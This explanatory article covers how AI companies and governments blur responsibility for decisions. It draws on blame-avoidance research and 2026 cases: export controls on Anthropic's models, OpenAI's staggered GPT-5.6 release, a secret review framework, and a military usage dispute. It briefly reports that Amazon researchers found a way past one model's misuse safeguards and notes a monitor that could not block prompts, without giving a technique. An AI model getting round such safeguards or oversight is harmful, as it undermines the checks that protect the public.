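# Blame-shifting between AI companies and governments

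## How firms and governments blur who made a decision

Blame-shifting means presenting a decision as another party's to escape criticism or liability for it. A company and a government can both do this when they shape a decision together, and AI companies now make some of their largest decisions with government involvement. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did so at the US government's request, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Someone who thinks such a release is too limited or too broad has no obvious person to complain to.

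### Accountability, blame avoidance and many hands

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to check against the facts, because people use the word for almost anything good about an institution. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as embarrassment on television, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. For a similar reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. A forum can use a published document to hold the actor to account,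 but publication doesn't ensure that any forum will.

A minister answers to a legislature, and a company answers to its shareholders, customers and regulators. When the minister tells the legislature that the company decided, the blame shifts away from the person the legislature can most easily punish. The company can likewise tell its customers that the government decided, which gives them less reason to stop buying its product.

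Political scientists call the motive "blame avoidance", usually citing R. Kent Weaver (1986) and Christopher Hood (2011). *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) summarises this literature as finding that people remember failures better than successes, and that voters punish local politicians for poor services more than they reward them for good ones. Politicians therefore care more about avoiding blame than about getting credit. Hood calls one way of avoiding it an "agency strategy", in which the politician hands a service to somebody else, who then takes the blame if it fails. If the public blames the politician anyway, Hood calls this "blame reversion".

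The economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, trace the idea of delegating to avoid blame back to Machiavelli, who advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. They also cite Roland Vaubel's 1986 argument that lending through the International Monetary Fund suited both borrowers and lenders. Borrowing governments could blame the Fund for painful conditions, while the governments that put up the money escaped the resentment those conditions caused.

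Blame can also be hard to assign when nobody is hiding anything. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute to a government's decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever sits at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He proposed judging each person by what they caused and how freely they acted. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists four familiar barriers to accountability for AI: many hands, software bugs that people treat as nobody's fault, scapegoating, and owners who take a system's benefits while disclaiming its harms. It also argues that in some arrangements of people and AI systems, no actor exists who could answer for the outcome. In a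 dispute between a company and a government, both are identifiable organisations that could answer, but outsiders do not know what each of them did.

### Four ways into a company's decision

A government demand is any attempt by a state to steer a company's decision, from a legal order to an informal request. Governments also influence companies' decisions by granting them permission and by buying from them. In each case, both parties can later shift blame by pointing to the other's role.

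| Route | What the company can say | What the government can say |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "We had to." | "The order set a limit. How they met it was up to them." |
| Informal request | "They asked, and we were in no position to refuse." | "We only asked. It was their choice." |
| Permission | "They approved it." | "We allowed it. Nobody made them do it." |
| Contract | "We supply the product. The customer decides how to use it." | "They agreed to the terms and did the work." |

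An order has legal force, and it normally leaves a document with a date and a legal basis that a court can review. That makes "we had to" the easiest of these claims to check. However, a gag order, which is a legal ban on revealing that a government demand arrived, can keep the document secret. An order's effects may also be broader than its wording. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and Axios described the effect as forcing the models off the market. A ban on foreigners is narrower than a withdrawal, so responsibility for the difference is debatable.

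Responsibility is harder to assign when officials press a company to do something that no law requires, a practice called jawboning. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though no statute required it to comply. In such cases, officials can truthfully say that the company was free to decline, while the company can truthfully say that the same government buys its products, regulates it and could make business difficult for it. Often nobody states the consequences of refusing, and a request leaves no formal order to appeal. A court can still rule on whether the request was really a threat, but only if somebody sues.

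Companies usually seek a government's permission on their own initiative. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a foreign buyer, and a firm applies for one because it wants the sale. If the buyer turns out to be a torturer, the seller points to the licence as evidence of its good conduct, and the licensing office replies that it judged an application and made no sale. A government's request to a company can also mean that the company's customers need permission. For example, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that the government had to clear customers before they could use GPT-5.6.

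When a government buys from a company, their contract sets out who does what. It typically fixes a price, a schedule and a standard of quality, but may include little about the use that later causes a scandal. Signing a contract does not always transfer legal responsibility to the company either. James and colleagues note that US courts have frequently treated public tasks performed by private parties as the state's own action.

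### Three questions for any case

On the usual reading of Thompson's test of cause and freedom, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. One can ask both companies and governments whether they meet these conditions.

A company that says a government forced it to act may have done the same thing anyway. If it had already planned the step, the government's demand was at most convenient, and "we had to" is misleading even if there was an order. Useful evidence includes plans made before the demand, the behaviour of competitors who received no demand, and what the company did once the pressure stopped. When a government permits an action rather than demanding it, the company plainly wanted to act and the government could have stopped it. The outcome depended on both, so neither can use the other as an excuse.

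A firm that says "we could not refuse" may mean that refusing would have led to prison for an executive, a fine, the loss of a large customer, or an awkward phone call. These are very different excuses. The claim is much weaker if another firm in the same position refused and went unpunished. The same test applies to a government that says it had to grant a licence or sign a contract.

Responsibility depends partly on who knew what at the time. A licensing officer who approved a sale based on a false description of the buyer is in a different position from one who read the warnings. Similarly, a company that handed over data without learning what the agency wanted it for is in a different position from one that knew. Who knew what is generally the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the evidence is in emails and internal memos that outsiders tend to see years later, if at all.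 By then, hindsight makes people seem better informed than they were.

### What experiments show about delegation and blame

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether handing a decision to somebody else reduces blame, using a game that students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points, each worth about $2.40, either equally, with 5 for each player, or unequally, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the two players called C. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterward, one of the Cs could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

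When A chose the unequal split directly, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the same split, the Cs took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The As seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent of them delegated when the Cs could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff for A, at 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unequal split directly.

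In one variation on the game, some As could delegate to a computerised die, which everyone knew would pick the unequal split 40 per cent of the time. Delegating to the die still reduced punishment. The Cs took 2.98 points from an A whose die came up unequal, compared with 4.64 from an A who chose the unequal split directly. In a ten-round version, the Cs did not change how they punished as they gained experience, while delegation rose from 53 per cent of decisions in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

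Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which predicted punishments better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. Suppose people expect a share α of As to choose the unequal split themselves, a share δ to delegate, and a share β of Bs to choose the unequal split when the choice reaches them. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unequal split is α + δβ. Delegating changes that chance to β, and B's unequal choice raises it to 1. Each player's responsibility is their share of the total rise:

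A's share = (β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

B's share = (1 − β) / (1 − α − δβ)

If delegating lowers the chance of an unequal split, B carries all of the responsibility. With the participants' actual choices (α = 0.17, δ = 0.56, β = 0.40), A's share is less than 2 per cent. The Cs were harsher on A, who lost about a quarter of the points they took from the pair, perhaps because A could have guaranteed a fair split and did not. If everybody knows that B will choose the unequal split (β = 1), delegating settles the outcome and A carries all of the responsibility. By this measure, an official who leaves a decision to a company whose answer is already known is fully responsible for the outcome.

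Delegation may change behaviour as well as blame. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to both parties feeling less responsible, with the agent feeling like someone carrying out orders. A company and a government could each sincerely come to feel less responsible for a joint decision in the same way.

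Using an intermediary does not always shift blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair split, and recipients punished both. But in Lucas Coffman's 2011 experiment, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, a player could take money from an intermediary, leaving the intermediary with nothing to pass on to the recipient. Observers punished this less than keeping the money directly, even though the intermediary had no real choice.

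James and colleagues tested blame in a more political setting, street repairs in England. They showed 1,000 members of an online panel three photographs of badly kept roads in an imaginary place called Normaltown, then told each of four groups of 250 something different about who ran the repairs. Participants rated how much they blamed local politicians on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants learned | Average blame of politicians |
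|---|---|
| Nothing about who ran repairs | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the council managed them | 76.4 |
| A private firm managed them under contract | 77.9 |

Compared with hands-on management by politicians, using an internal unit lowered blame by 4.2 points and using a private firm lowered it by 2.7 points. The team could not distinguish the second drop from chance and concluded that contracting out did not protect politicians, which was probably too strong a conclusion for groups of this size. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that contracting out did reduce blame, though such effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West. In the 2016 experiment, politicians received the least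 blame when people heard nothing about who was in charge.

Other studies of contracting have found less clear results. Marvel and Girth (2016) found mixed support for the ideas that blame depends on whether the provider is a public agency or a contractor, and on how many links separate it from politicians. The survey experiment in *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?*, about a failed military operation, suggests that using private soldiers may even increase the public's blame. So a government deflects less blame by saying it hired a contractor than by saying the contractor made the decision, and hiring one may not deflect any blame where people dislike the contractor.

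None of these experiments involves two organisations that both deny having made the decision. In Zurich the Cs knew who had chosen, and in Normaltown the council's website said who managed the roads and nobody disputed it. The results show that people tend to blame whoever they see making the choice, but not whom they blame when it is disputed who chose. The nearest evidence is a 2009 game by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, also covered in Bartling and Fischbacher's survey of earlier work, in which chance sometimes imposed a bad result and recipients could not tell when it had. The deciding players tended to use this uncertainty as cover for choosing the bad result themselves. This suggests that doubt is useful to whoever made the decision, but chance cannot deny responsibility as a government can.

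### When the other party really did decide

Saying "they decided" is not always an excuse. A company that obeys a valid order and says so is giving an accurate account, and may be the only one able to tell the public that the order exists. It can also be reasonable for a government and a company to decide something together. Elected officials have good reasons to want a say over products that could damage national security, and companies have good reasons to take part because they know their own technology best.

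*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) offers a test for telling an honest shared decision from a dishonest one. Someone launders their agency when they are responsible for a matter, bring in another person or process that helps to cause the result, and credit it with qualities such as neutrality, which obscures their own part, so that they fail to account for what they are responsible for. In the paper's example, a university department head who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee of people known to want the same, then tells the angry professors that the committee decided. A second head has the same wish and also expects a committee to agree, but appoints one out of a real commitment to democratic government. The two cases look identical from outside, but the second head owes an explanation only for setting up the committee and can give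 a true one, whereas the first has engineered the outcome and is concealing it.

The same test works on officials and executives. An official who makes the wanted answer clear in a private meeting and then calls the result voluntary resembles the first department head, while one who leaves a release decision to a company because the law gives the government no say resembles the second. Applying the test requires knowing what people intended and what they said in private, so it again depends on who knew what.

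People can be held responsible even when some of the facts are missing. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves gaps in individual responsibility. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace a harm all the way back, yet responsibility still attaches to decisions that people made in design, deployment and governance. Holding one party responsible also doesn't make the other less responsible. An official can be responsible for pressing a company to act, and the company can be responsible for giving in.

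## The 2026 disputes over releasing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI releases. It issued a legal order covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic launched them, and made an informal request covering OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had not launched yet. Both actions came within four weeks of a presidential order that described government review of new models as voluntary.

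### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government computers against hackers. Section 3 concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered". It also gives the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and help officials choose those partners.

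Section 3(c) also provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have under other laws, and section 5 leaves those powers intact. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. So the Commerce Department could still hold up a release under export law, and the company could not rely on section 3(c) to sue.

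Voluntary testing was already routine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing office, had worked under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that those agreements had new terms and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed up.

### The Commerce Department's letter

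On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

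At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Export rules normally work through published regulations, but they also allow the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not publish these letters, that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that public restrictions often follow. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions that Nvidia received some in 2025.

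BIS can also issue is-informed letters quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off for these letters, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July. At the hearing, reported by S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no such review had taken place before the letter to Anthropic.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that risk ending up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011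 and 2014 held that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked the power. The law professor Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

### Why Americans lost access too

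According to a Bloomberg report that News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) republished, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic turned both models off for everybody. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that tried Fable 5 every minute, and the model stopped working at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

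Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, that the "net effect" of the order was that it had to disable the models for all customers. It later explained that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is convincing for the first night, because a company could not sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship in an evening. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the rule also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

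The explanation is weaker for the 18 days that followed. Some organisations, such as defence contractors, already know the citizenship of their staff, and Anthropic could perhaps have restored access to those organisations first. Anthropic did not say in either of its two posts whether it considered this.

Anthropic also described the order as a little stronger than it was. It told customers that the government had directed it to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, whereas the letter required a licence for such access. This made little difference that evening, because Anthropic had no licence, but the company's statement did not mention that the letter allowed it to apply for one.

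The two sides disagree more seriously about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Politico also reported several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. So the parties did talk, but they dispute how serious the problem was and how much time Anthropic had to deal with it.

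No agreed scale existed for judging how serious the bypass was. Officials thought it was serious enough to stop the release. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that weaker models already on sale, including some from its competitors, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. A source told Axios that the government might never have used export controls if such a scale had existed.

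Sacks's account also bears on who decided that Americans would lose access. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and, when it did neither, imposed a rule that the company could obey that night only by withdrawing the model. If officials knew this would happen, they got what they had asked for without ordering it in writing, and on Bartling and Fischbacher's measure they would carry all the responsibility for the shutdown. If they expected Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, they share responsibility with the company, which chose the safest way to comply. No public evidence shows which outcome they expected.

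On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions whose answers would help to settle this (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The questions included when officials first raised their concerns, whether they had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide on restoring access. The lawmakers wanted answers by 26 June. Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the government had given no official explanation for the restrictions at that point.

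Kessler gave a partial explanation in July. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's warning, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks itself. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic cites CAISI for the opposite conclusion. It writes that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong. CAISI's analysis from before 12 June would show whether the letter had a technical basis.

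### How the controls ended

Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees in a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter of 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

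In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without giving details. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution" and called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It had argued from the first evening that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

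Legion, an Anthropic customer, blamed the US government for its loss of access to Fable and sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The legal technology start-up, which has employees in Canada, claimed among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. Legion dropped the case when access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether the letter was lawful.

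### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Axios reported that Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

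OpenAI announced the models on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that "at their request" it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It did not name the partners or say how many there were. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

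Altman was blunter on social media, calling the limited preview "bad news" and writing that it replaced an open launch that OpenAI had planned. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post. Altman's post is the best public evidence on whether OpenAI would have limited the release without the government's request, and it suggests that OpenAI would not have. But OpenAI's announcement said that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a "phased release" partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way of misusing a model. Readers could therefore blame the government for the delay or credit OpenAI for its caution, depending on whether they approved of the limited release.

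It is also unclear who chose the partners. "Shared with the government" could mean only that OpenAI notified officials. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the first users were customers whom the government had approved, and that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. If OpenAI could still admit a customer after negative feedback, then it made the choice, but neither side has said whether it could.

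On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch. This followed further testing by CAISI, during which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public that Thursday, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that any testing was voluntary. The official cited the executive order.

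Other officials had described the system differently. In June, one official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, as Nolan also reported. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

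| Statement | Beside section 3(c) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 June: the limited preview was "at their request" | Consistent, since a request is not a licensing requirement. |
| Axios' source, 7 July: OpenAI got the "green light" | Inconsistent if it means permission. Consistent if it means that officials had finished testing and dropped their request. |
| White House official, 7 July: "No such permission is required or granted" | Consistent, and accurate for GPT-5.6. Fable 5 did need a licence for foreign users between 12 and 30 June. |
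| Administration official, June: future models at this level must go through the government | Inconsistent, since this describes mandatory preclearance. |
| Kessler, July: BIS has "tools" for companies that stay off the voluntary path | Consistent with the wording, because the tools come from export law. It makes the path much harder to refuse. |

OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But the request came less than two weeks after the Fable 5 order, which, if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic received within hours of refusing to fix or withdraw its model. Anthropic, the only comparable company that reportedly refused, lost its newest product for more than two weeks. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of an order cannot explain all of its cooperation, but it may well explain why OpenAI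 gave up the open launch.

### The unpublished testing framework

Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but that the White House would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House and agreed to it. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

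Nolan pieced together some of the contents from sources and other outlets. The framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state-of-the-art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it defined neither condition clearly. Companies may submit a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees may have only limited access.

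Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) reported on 9 September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to the latest report, from CBS News.

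There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the rules secret, because a list of the exact hacking skills that make a model "covered" might help attackers. The executive order classifies that test. But attackers would gain little from knowing which official runs the review, what happens to a company that declines, or whether a company can appeal. Unless those details are public, nobody outside the process can check whether a company followed the rules or whether officials treated two companies alike. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, made a similar point: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

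With the framework in place, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google said it was waiting to gather feedback and improve its guardrails, and that a wider release would follow "as soon as possible" (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It also mentioned that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release (TrustList, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google released the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

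Google's Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each spent 13 days in limited release. OpenAI attributed its delay to a government request, while Google presented its own as a product decision and mentioned the government separately. The government may have asked nothing of Google, in which case Google's account is complete. Or such requests may have become so routine that companies no longer mention them. The public could tell which is true if it knew what the government asks of companies under the framework.

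### Cooperation or licensing

On one reading, everyone involved has described real cooperation more or less accurately. The government asked OpenAI to wait, OpenAI agreed and said so publicly on the day of the announcement, and the White House correctly replied that OpenAI did not legally need permission. The companies had worked with CAISI for two years. Officials had a plausible reason for concern because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one hacking benchmark. The delay was short, and Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman afterwards called it "a very productive process". Asad Ramzanali, who worked on technology policy under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts to set rules were right for the companies and the government, although "we should never have been here".

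Altman's praise is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and has good reason to be polite. His comments before the wide release were less warm. The public statements by OpenAI and the White House are better evidence because they are consistent with each other. "At their request" and "no such permission is required" can both be true, and neither party tried to hide the request.

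Another reading is that the United States now has a licensing system for which nobody is accountable. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government created one through a combination of steps: it used export controls against Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit a release, reportedly cleared the wider launch, and wrote a secret framework for later models. It now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, as a licensing office would. Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, has called this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or public transparency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "de facto" licensing.

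The practical worry is that officials could play favourites, by reviewing one company's model quickly and holding up a rival's, or by refusing early access to a customer they disliked. The think tank imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. It offers no evidence that this kind of favouritism has happened, and it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it argues that outsiders could not tell if officials were playing favourites, because the criteria and the list of trusted partners are secret. Some suspect that officials singled Anthropic out because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, and public criteria would make it easier to check.

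The licensing argument has a gap because no company is known to have refused a request under the new framework. A true licensing requirement stops any release that lacks approval, and the only example so far is an order that predated the framework and that Commerce withdrew after 18 days. The argument therefore depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. Kessler's remark matters here because he is in charge of export controls and told Congress that companies that stay off the voluntary path face the same tools. His remark makes the second reading more persuasive on whether companies can refuse, though the first is right that the companies' statements were mostly accurate.

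It has also been harder to hold anyone accountable for the informal request than for the order. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, Kessler had to defend it before a House committee, and a customer sued over it. In OpenAI's case, the government has published no written request, and nobody has publicly taken responsibility for making one. The official who told Axios that the decision rested entirely with the companies was not named.

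## Who answers for military use of AI

Governments also buy AI, and they expect to decide how to use it. Suppliers have usually been happy to agree, because they can then say after a scandal that the customer was responsible. In early 2026, however, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out because Anthropic wanted to share the decision about how its models were used and the department refused.

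### How a contract divides the decision

A supplier can limit a model technically, by training it to refuse certain tasks or adding filters that block them. It can also write a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts in the contract. Unlike a technical limit, a usage policy works only if the customer follows it, and the supplier can enforce it only if it learns of a breach.

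The 2026 dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, which Judge Rita Lin called "a purely contractual limit" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, Anthropic trained Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security customers, but could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter the model or switch it off once it was running on the department's systems. A monitoring system scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The department also used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic was often an indirect supplier.

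An "all lawful uses" clause removes the supplier's own restrictions and leaves the law as the only limit on use. The department's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows, and because much military and intelligence work is secret, their decision is often final. Suppose a unit wants to run a model over location data bought from advertising brokers. If the contract bans mass surveillance, the supplier can object that this is a breach, but if it allows all lawful uses, the supplier can object only if it can show that the unit is breaking the law.

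### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Department of War began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

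In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On weapons, its argument was mainly about reliability. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet do the job dependably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that giving up these limits would contradict its values.

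The department held that the law already set the limits and that a vendor should not add others. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

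Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the technology could not safely handle some uses. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

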